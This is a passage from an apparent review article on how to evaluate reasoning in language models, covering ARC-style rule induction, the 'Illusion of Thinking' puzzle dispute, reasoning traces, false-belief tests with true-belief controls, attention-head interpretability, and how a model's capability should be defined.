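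The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at temperature 1, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. Each reply had to contain a rule in words and an output grid. They then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The human data came from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as coloured images. The table shows the results when the models could run Python code.

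| | Grids correct | Intended rule, among correct grids | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Mitchell compares people, who gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, with the models, which gave it about 70% of the time. The human figure, 91.1% before rounding, leaves out rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If many of the unclear rules came from people who had noticed an unintended pattern, the true gap is smaller. A safer comparison uses only rules that were definitely unintended or wrong. These accompanied about 27% of correct grids for o3 and Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

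In one puzzle, the right output is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude, working with digits that stood for the colours, found the digits that appear least often, sorted them, and returned the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule gave the right grid. In the invented row "1 5 8", for example, every digit appears once, so the rule returns 5, which is also the middle digit. In "5 1 8" it still returns 5, but the middle digit is 1. A person looking at colours could not have found this rule, because it depends on the digits, which stand for the colours only by convention. Nobody has tested whether people given the digits would take similar shortcuts.

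When the models received images instead of digits, the rules they stated showed some understanding that their output grids did not. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but produced a correct output for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects in slightly the wrong place.

### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

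The models stated these rules in their replies, not in their reasoning traces, so they may have written them after settling on a grid. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule described the accompanying grid in more than 90% of cases in every setting. This doesn't establish that the models used the rules they stated, because a grid can fit more than one rule. For the row "1 5 8", for example, a reply of 5 fits both Claude's rule and the intended one. A wrong grid that follows from an unintended rule is stronger evidence that the model used that rule, because the intended rule would have produced a different grid. Mitchell calls stated rules only a first approximation to an explanation of why a model gave its answer.

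The rules also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the grids three times, and each model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of those grids. A single unintended rule is therefore poor evidence of how a model usually solves that puzzle, though the overall proportion of rules in each category was stable.

A firmer test is to remove the suspected shortcut. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1, the harder set of puzzles on which ConceptARC is modelled, with symbols such as "&" and "#". GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. They conclude that such models have overfitted to the digits. The symbols may also be harder for a model to read as a grid, but the drop shows that part of the score depended on an arbitrary choice of characters.

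Another option is to give each puzzle more test grids, since an unintended rule is unlikely to work on all of them. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the open models they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. If its chance of success had been the same on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it must have found a dependable rule for some of them. For many others, it had either a rule that worked only some of the time or a good rule that it sometimes misapplied. Accuracy on the grids can't distinguish between these explanations, but the model's stated rule would help.

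### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known attempt to learn about reasoning from the steps as well as the answers led to a public argument in 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, all then at Apple, used four puzzles that they could make steadily harder:

- the Tower of Hanoi, with more disks
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides
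- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles the models did about as well without reasoning, or better. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps rather than discovering them.

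Claude's traces showed when the model reached correct and wrong solutions, which neither its accuracy nor its final list of moves could reveal. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it explored wrong solutions before finding a correct one. Past the point where accuracy collapsed, the traces contained no correct solution, so the model had not found the answer and then discarded it.

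In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment had created the failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the models had been marked wrong on those items. He also argued that long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi run into output limits, and that models sometimes stop early and write that they are doing so to save space. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

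The table shows how quickly the puzzle grows. It uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, and the last two columns give the chance of a perfect solution if errors on different moves are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | All correct if each move is 99% reliable | If each is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
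| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 |

Lawsen is right about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the items with six or more pairs, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs up, even though three pairs can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, enough to write out a solution for 12 disks, and they failed at eight. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. But with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40, and trying to save space would not explain a mistake there.

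The last two columns point to another problem with the word "collapse". A model that gets 99% of moves right, however many disks there are, will usually solve the puzzle with five disks but almost never with ten, much as scoring whole lists of digits made abilities seem to appear suddenly. The position of the first error helps test whether accuracy per move stays constant. If it stays at 99%, the first error in a long solution should come after about 100 moves on average, whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error came after more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. Each size had only 25 runs and first errors vary a lot by chance, so this is modest evidence that larger puzzles made each move less reliable.

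Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each output short, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was evidently a poor guide to how hard the puzzle was.

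Later work has solved longer problems, mostly by changing the conditions the models work under. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that used language models to complete more than a million steps, the number the 20-disk puzzle requires, without a mistake. The whole system achieved this, and a single model writing one long trace might still fail. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two frontier models still broke down on problems with many steps when they had no tools, and did much better when they could run code.

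Shojaee and colleagues object that letting models use tools would defeat the purpose of the test, as software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Whether it would depends on which ability is being tested. Writing code doesn't show whether a model can carry out a long procedure reliably by itself. A correct program is reasonable evidence that the model knows how to solve the puzzle, although the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example that a model could have memorised. The 2025 experiments showed that the models of the time could not execute long procedures reliably, but not that their reasoning on shorter problems was an illusion.

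### Does a longer trace mean more effort?

Psychologists use response times to estimate how much work a problem takes, and the number of tokens in a trace might play the same role for a model. Researchers can sometimes count the tokens without seeing the text, as Shojaee and colleagues did with o3-mini. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces, both within one kind of problem and between different kinds.

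Such a correlation shows that some of the same features make problems require more work from both people and models, but not that they solve the problems in the same way. In long addition, for example, a person may carry digits while a model writes out the sum and checks it twice, and both will take longer as the numbers get longer. To learn more, a researcher could compare problems of equal length that require different amounts of work, or look for problems where two theories of how people solve them predict different response times.

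Trace length also stops tracking difficulty in some conditions. In the Apple experiments, the reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. On the easiest puzzles, some of the length came from the models exploring wrong solutions after they had found the right one. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the Tower of Hanoi together, the pair often used many tokens making legal moves back and forth without progress. Length probably measures effort best when the model answers correctly and the problem is well within its reach.

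### When should reasoning be switched off?

Researchers often want to compare a model's judgments with ones that people make in a second or two, such as when a native speaker presses a key to accept or reject a sentence. If the model first writes a page about the sentence's grammar, the comparison may be between a quick impression and a worked solution. Switching reasoning off is then fairer, and it also makes the answer probabilities easier to interpret. Leaving it on is fairer for a puzzle that people solve with unlimited time and a pencil. If a commercial model doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, the researcher can at least use the lowest setting and report it.

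Reasoning usually raises scores on problems with many steps, as it did for GPT-5.4 on the ordering tasks, but it doesn't raise them on every test. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports that the ordinary instruction-tuned models outperformed the thinking models on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. The result was similar on the easiest of the Apple puzzles.

An average gain from thinking can also hide losses on single items. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gave 149 puzzles to three models with thinking on and off. ChatGPT solved 89 with thinking and 44 without, and only three of the 44 were puzzles it missed when thinking. Another model solved 81 with thinking and 69 without, but 25 of the 69 were puzzles it missed when thinking. On those 25, reasoning may have led the model away from a correct first answer, or the two runs may have differed by chance. If repeated runs confirm a loss, the traces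 are worth reading to find where the model abandoned the right answer.

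## What have these methods shown about reasoning over false beliefs?

Researchers have used most of these methods to study the ability to work out what another person believes when that belief is wrong. This is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others.

### The false-belief test and its control

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. They asked the children where Maxi would look when he came home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi did not see the move. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the children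 aged 3 to 4 answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9.

A child who names the place where the chocolate really is will fail. But anyone who always names the first place will pass without considering what Maxi saw. A true-belief control catches this by having Maxi watch his mother move the chocolate, so that he should look in the green cupboard.

| Strategy | False-belief story | True-belief story |
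|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the object is now | Wrong | Right |
| Name the place where it was first | Right | Wrong |
| Work out what the character saw | Right | Right |

Young children find true-belief stories easier, so the false-belief stories are the informative ones when testing them. When testing language models, the true-belief controls have turned out to matter just as much.

### From Kosinski's claim to a comparison with adults

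In February 2023, Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. Tomer Ullman replied the same month with altered versions of the stories Kosinski had used to test them. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to the wrong answer, that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

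The 2024 version of Kosinski's study answered some of the criticism. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Each task came with true-belief controls, and a model got credit only if it answered every version correctly, so one that always answered with what the label said would have scored zero.

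In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with adults on a range of theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief stories and better than people on tests of irony and other non-literal language. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that adults also sometimes failed altered false-belief stories. They consider it unsettled whether this kind of fragility distinguishes models from people.

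The steepest recorded drop in accuracy comes from a 2025 study in which Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to generate stories, varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves objects. On the stories they selected to be difficult for models, GPT-4o scored 9% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%. These scores show that hard cases exist, but not how often the models would fail on stories not selected for difficulty.

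### The 192 passages

Sean Trott and colleagues wrote a more systematic test in 2023. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back, and the passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the". There are 12 such scenarios, and each has 16 versions, because four features can each take two values:

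- whether the first character sees the move
- whether the last sentence says what the character thinks or uses an action verb, as in "David goes to get the wine from the"
- which location the passage mentions first
- which location it mentions last

Changing what David sees creates an altered item, while the other three changes create paraphrases. The last two of these would reveal whether a model is just naming the first or the latest location. Each of 613 people completed one passage, and about 82.7% of their answers were right.

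In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the passages to 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the log odds of the starting location over the final one, which should be higher when the character did not know about the move. The log odds shifted significantly with the character's knowledge in 14 of the models, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model, OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an accuracy gain of about eight percentage points.

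Log odds can show that a character's knowledge affects a model even when accuracy does not. Suppose a model's log odds are 3 when David misses the move and 1 when he sees it. The model names the starting location both times, so it scores 50%, the same as a model whose log odds don't change with what David saw. Something like this may have happened with Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, one of seven larger models that Trott and colleagues tested separately. It was right on 57.8% of the passages, but its log odds shifted significantly with the character's knowledge, as did those of the other six models.

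Models trained to answer questions might find it harder to complete a sentence, even if they can reason about false beliefs. Trott and colleagues therefore asked 21 instruction-tuned models directly where a character named David thinks the wine is. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% with sentence completion to 62% with questions, but the best models did not improve, so the format explains little of the gap between models and people. The sample did not include closed models, and none of the models wrote out any reasoning before answering.

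### The effect of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models from six families on the same passages and examined the wording of the last sentence closely. The table shows their results for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of the first stage of training, with averages calculated from their figures.

| Last sentence | Story | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thinks" | False belief | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
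| "Thinks" | True belief | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| "Thinks" | Average | 52% | 63% | 56% | 67% |
| Action verb | False belief | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Action verb | True belief | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Action verb | Average | 51% | 52% | 72% | 79% |

The 13B model mostly named the starting location whether or not the character had seen the move, so it got only 19% of the true-belief stories right (second row), far below chance. Averaged over both kinds of story, it did worse than the 7B model. A researcher who had used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would have missed this and might have concluded that the larger models outperform adults, because accuracy on those stories climbed from 29% to 98%.

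The results are more encouraging when an action verb replaces "thinks". The average rises from about chance in the two smaller models to 79% in the largest, so the larger models seem to use what the character saw. The four scores for the 13B model average 64%, about ten points below the best score Trott and colleagues report for a model of that size and family. The two groups tested different stages of training and computed word probabilities slightly differently, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

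The 17 models showed the same crossover, with "thinks" helping on false-belief stories and hurting on true-belief ones. Larger models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. In *CogBattery* (2026), by contrast, 54 models averaged 77% on false-belief stories and 89% on true-belief ones, while people scored about 98% and 99%. Most of those models have fewer than 27 billion parameters, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that small OLMo 2 models struggle more with false beliefs.

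Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the verb "thinks" affects models' answers because it implies that the belief may be false. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" sounds odd from a speaker who knows that Bo went, since "knows" would fit better. Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or wrong, and a model could learn that association from text. To test whether the association drives the answers, the researchers took the difference in OLMo 2 7B Instruct's internal activity between wordings with "thinks" and wordings with an action verb, then added it while the model read other scenarios with an action verb. Accuracy rose on false-belief stories and fell on true-belief ones. Subtracting the difference while the model read true-belief stories with "thinks" raised accuracy.

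Trott and colleagues reanalysed the human answers and found that "thinks" also pushed people towards the starting location, about as much as it pushed the typical model. But what the character saw had a much larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models. A preference for the starting location after "thinks" is therefore not a defect in itself, and may even reflect good knowledge of English. The larger OLMo 2 models go wrong because the verb affects their answers more than the story does.

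Instruction tuning reduced the bias, mainly by improving answers to false-belief stories with an action verb. Reasoning-oriented training raised overall accuracy but strengthened the bias, and it worsened results on those same stories and on true-belief ones. The finding about reasoning-oriented training rests on few models, because only OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 had reasoning versions in the sample. The scores came from the probabilities of fixed completions, apparently with no reasoning trace before them, so they reflect only the models' immediate answers.

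Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of the OLMo models and found none of the passages, so those models cannot have memorised them verbatim. But stories with the same plot are common, and a model could have learned the usual ending from them.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

Even a perfect score on all 192 passages would not show how a model reached its answers. It might use a mechanism for tracking beliefs, recall a memorised plot, or apply a general method for handling outdated information. Sahin and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by examining the internals of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some checks on Gemma-2-27B-it.

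The three tasks have the same structure. In one belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In the photograph task, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. Psychologists devised such "false photograph" tests because a photograph can be out of date but has no mind. The third task is a short Python program. After `b = a.copy()`, replacing an item in the list `a` does not change `b`, whereas after `b = a` it changes both. Each task also has a version in which nothing goes out of date, such as a photograph taken after the move.

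The researchers then looked for the attention heads that make the difference. An attention head is a small component of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and this model has 1,920 of them. For each head, they ran two matched prompts, replaced its output on one with its output on the other, and measured how far the answer moved:

effect of a head = log odds of the predicted answer after the swap − log odds before it

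The "predicted answer" is the one the model should switch to if the head carries the information in question. The alternative is the answer that was correct for the prompt.

Attention heads in roughly the middle-to-late layers (29 to 35) responded to whether the belief had diverged from the world, while heads in later layers (36 to 46) mainly retrieved the answer. When both the divergence and the answer changed, the sum of their separate effects predicted the combined effects almost perfectly (r = 0.98). The divergence heads had similar effects from task to task. Across all heads, the correlation in effects was 0.87 between the belief and code tasks, 0.85 between the photograph and code tasks, and 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks.

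Correlations could arise without a shared signal, so Sahin and colleagues also transferred the signal between tasks. They took the average difference in 22 divergence heads between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs and added it while the model read a belief story. This moved the log odds towards the other answer by 23.2 more than a random change of the same size did. The signal from belief stories moved them by 20.9, and the signal from Python code by 15.6. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, and the belief signal had only 36% of the effect on code that code's own signal had.

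Behavioural tests could not have shown that the model uses the same attention heads for false-belief stories and Python lists. A model that had only memorised false-belief plots would not be expected to share heads in this way. The result also makes a pass weaker evidence of theory of mind, because the model seems to rely largely on mechanisms that treat Alice's belief like an old photograph. In people, brain-imaging studies have found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though some researchers dispute how specialised it is.

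Sahin and colleagues did not find belief-specific heads, but they acknowledge that such heads could exist. Their belief stories came from only three templates and involved a single change, so a very abstract template could still explain the success. They did not test one character's belief about another's, or the varied plots on which Sclar and colleagues saw models fail. Neither study shows whether "thinks" acts through the divergence heads. If it does, that would connect this mechanism to the bias in the 192 passages.

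Two other studies of models' internal activity report partly similar findings. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes how a model attaches an identifier to a piece of information and later uses a copy of that identifier to retrieve the information. Another such identifier depends on whether one character can see what another does. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), which used stories designed to block simple shortcuts, reports that models reuse the internal slot for simple beliefs when they track beliefs about beliefs.

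### What happens when models reason first?

Written reasoning can raise scores on false-belief questions while lowering them on true-belief questions. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested several models on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories in which objects are moved. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and setting | False belief | True belief | Average |
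|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o, with a chain of thought | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief stories, but its average score did not change. It apparently became more likely to answer as if a character was mistaken. By contrast, o1's true-belief score rose with effort, while its false-belief score hardly changed. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show whether current models have the same bias.

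In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that long reasoning hurts performance on harder items. They compared nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. One benchmark, HiToM, includes deceptive characters and asks what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9%, compared with 69.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering. Most of R1's errors came in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

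A limit on output length may explain those errors. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, or roughly 8,200 characters at about four characters a token. If the limit applied to R1, many of its long responses may have stopped before reaching an answer. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers cut its reasoning off at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Counting the unfinished responses would show how much of the effect comes from the limit. Harder questions also tend to produce both longer traces and more errors, so length need not be the cause.

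Removing the answer options from HiToM also raised R1's accuracy, from 54.9% to 69.1%, but Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues, who ran the test, conclude from the traces that reasoning models were trying to justify options from the list instead of following the story. If so, the options would be an auxiliary demand for reasoning models but would help models that answer without reasoning. But checking as many as 15 options also makes the output longer, so the output limit could also have lowered R1's accuracy when the options were included.

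Reasoning models did better on one of the two other benchmarks, ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, but generally worse on the other, ToMATO, which uses conversations. Reasoning evidently does not improve theory-of-mind scores as reliably as it improves mathematics scores.

### Traces on altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used traces to find out why models fail. They tested Claude with thinking on and off, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All of them passed the standard false-belief stories, apart from one error by Grok-3-mini on a story about a belief about a belief. The researchers then wrote new altered stories based on Ullman's principles, because his originals may by now be in the training data.

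With thinking off, Claude earned 7 out of 14 points. With thinking on, it earned full marks on 10 of the 14 questions and no marks on the other four, which came from two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. No model gave the intended answer, which is that Adu will look on the suitcase because he can see the flower there.

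Claude's reasoning summary correctly follows the flower from chest to suitcase, then calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. The summary therefore shows that the model's mistake was not considering what Adu could see when he returned. It doesn't establish that recognising the familiar plot caused the error, because models wrote similar phrases on ordinary stories that they got right, and a summary may leave out what decided the answer.

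De Haan and colleagues think the story requires a reader to picture the room. The story may also be a poor test item, because it ends by stating that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". Some people might take that as a cue to answer "chest", and the study has no human answers to check this against.

Another trace shows a problem with a test item more clearly. Jake's friend has told him that a shoe box contains toys, but the box is labeled "nike shoes". The question is "Jake is a shoe enthusiast, he is delighted to find it. True/False?" DeepSeek R1 reasoned correctly that Jake expects toys and should not be delighted. It then took the words "he is delighted" as part of the story and answered "true". If only the answer were marked, this would look like a failure to understand Jake's belief, even though the model had worked it out.

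Asking a model to explain its answer can lead it to change that answer. In another story, Jake puts toys in the box and writes the misleading label himself. Answering without thinking, Claude said that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it wrote "You're right to question this!" and gave the correct answer. They gave it half marks and interpret the result as a sign that the model had the ability but did not use it reliably. The question may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong, as requests to think again seem to have done in Pawitan and Holmes's experiments.

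### Several questions about one conversation

Newer models still do worse than people when they have to answer every question about a conversation correctly. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran part of FANToM, a 2023 benchmark in which people join and leave a conversation and so miss some of what the others say. Models have to say what a participant believes, who could answer a given question, and who knows a given piece of information. Under the strict score, a model gets credit for a scenario only if all its answers about it are right.

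In 2023, the best strict score by a model was GPT-4's 12.3%. In the rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. People scored 87.5% in the original study. The rerun used 174 sets of questions, enough that the 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and people is unlikely to come from the choice of sets alone. But a language model graded the new answers, while the human answers were graded with the original study's older method.

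The strict score also magnifies small differences, as scoring whole lists of digits does. A model with a 92% chance of answering each of five independent questions correctly has a 66% chance of getting all five right. The models did best when a question offered two concrete options and worse when they had to list everyone who knew something. GPT-5.5 tended to leave people out unless it was explicit in the conversation that they had learned the information. The model may still have tracked who was present but applied too strict a standard for what counts as knowing.

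At least one item has a doubtful answer key. In it, a character, Nina, enters and another participant greets her as Elena, who had been there earlier. The model answered that this participant believes Nina knows what Elena heard. The benchmark marks that answer wrong, though it is reasonable if he has mistaken Nina for Elena. In the discussion under the post, the author agreed that examining the reasoning as well as the answers could help identify such cases.

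### The missing repetitions

No published study seems to have run false-belief items many times on a current reasoning model and reported the spread of answers. Gong and colleagues used temperature 0 where they could, as did de Haan and colleagues. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes answers more robust, but they leave a pass@k comparison to future work. Claude's three-point advantage with thinking on is weak support for that conclusion, because a few answers changing by chance between runs could produce it.

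Repeated runs would also clarify a result from HiToM. Of the deepest questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without reasoning, 49 only with reasoning, and 39 only without it. Gong and colleagues infer that the two modes have complementary strengths. To support this, they would need to show that a second run gives the same 49 questions right only with reasoning and the same 39 right only without it.

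The closest work on sampling concerns small models. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared five ways of generating an answer, one of which raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on false-belief items to 64.5%. However, the model's reasoning could still confuse what was true with what the character believed. *DEL-ToM* (2025) addresses that problem by checking each update a small model makes to a character's belief, since a correct final answer might be a guess.

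### What each method contributed

True-belief controls and the change from "thinks" to an action verb did the most to correct how false-belief scores were interpreted. They showed that a model can score almost perfectly on false-belief tasks and still be strongly biased towards assuming that people are mistaken. Log odds showed that some models with poor accuracy were still sensitive to what a character had seen, and made it possible to measure small changes in the attention-head experiments.

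Traces have been most useful for diagnosing single items. They distinguished a failure to consider what Adu could see from a failure to track the flower, and they showed that a badly worded question can hide a correct inference. Researchers have hardly used stated confidence in this work. For current reasoning models, the most useful next experiment would combine the methods by running matched true- and false-belief stories many times, with both wordings, and reading the traces where the answers change.

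## When the measures disagree, which one shows what the model can do?

Suppose another invented model, Model E, is given the item about Dana, Ruth and Maya. When the text ends at "the older one is", Model E gives "Dana" a probability of 0.90. When the item ends with the question "Who is older, Dana or Maya?", greedy decoding produces "Maya", and at temperature 1 the model answers "Dana" in only 6 of 20 runs. If the passage begins "Maya is younger than Ruth", the model gets the completion wrong too. Whether Model E can work out who is older depends on what counts as having a capacity, and researchers disagree about that.

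### Probabilities as competence

Hu and Levy suggest that if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, the natural place to look for it is the probabilities they give to strings of words. The models' answers to prompts would then be performance. On this view, Model E has the information that Dana is older but fails to use it when prompted.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. In his view, extra time and resources don't help a language model, though more time can help a person who loses track of a long sentence. Hu and Levy interpret him as saying that a model always computes the same next-word probabilities from the same text, so its behaviour can't fall short of what it knows. They reply that models correct some of their errors when given examples in the prompt or when writing out their reasoning before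 answering. Reasoning models have since made Katzir's claim about time harder to defend. GPT-5.4 did far better on long ordering problems at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning.

A more serious difficulty is that a prompted answer also comes from the model's probabilities, and it isn't obvious why the bare sentence should reveal competence better than the prompt does. The proposal is most plausible for grammar, where the relative probability of two sentences is close to the preference being studied. For Model E, "Dana" may be probable only because the text mentions her first. A high probability is a good reason not to treat a failed prompt as proof that the model lacks a capacity, but it doesn't show that the model has it.

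### A whole family of items

Jiang and Zhai would say that Model E lacks the competence, because they require the same rule to work for problems of any size and in any equivalent wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also assesses capability across a group of similar items, which it calls a "capability slice", but requires only a consistent pattern of behaviour across the group. It treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the cause may be unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer.

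The strict standard would imply that people lack the grammatical rule for nested clauses, because they often misjudge sentences that contain them and nobody can follow a sentence with fifty. Linguists usually attribute these failures to limited memory instead. A defender of the strict standard can accept the same explanation for a model if there is evidence for it besides the failures themselves. A memory limit is a reasonable explanation if errors increase with the length of the list and disappear when the model can write down intermediate results. It would not explain why Model E fails on a three-person item when "older" is changed to "younger".

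The researcher also has to choose the family before seeing the results. Otherwise, it is usually easy to find a description that fits the items the model happened to pass, and a family defined that way gives any model a perfect record.

### What the model would do if it tried

Philosophers have long analysed human ability by saying that someone can do a thing if they would do it when they tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), adapt this to language models. On their account, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which it reliably gets items right when it tries. A model counts as trying when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. They use the word "trying" for convenience and do not assume that the model has intentions.

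They propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the researcher alters something relevant to the task, and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model whose prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57" will also answer correctly, but only by coincidence, since it will still output 57 after the change to 24. The test also prevents researchers from crediting a model with a capacity because they found a prompt that gives away the answer.

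In practice, the researcher specifies in advance a test of whether the model is trying to do the task, runs many items under several sets of conditions, and discards every output that fails the test. If the remaining outputs are reliably right under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability. A fair comparison of two models may therefore need a different prompt for each. On this account, examples in a prompt can make a model try the intended task, while a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

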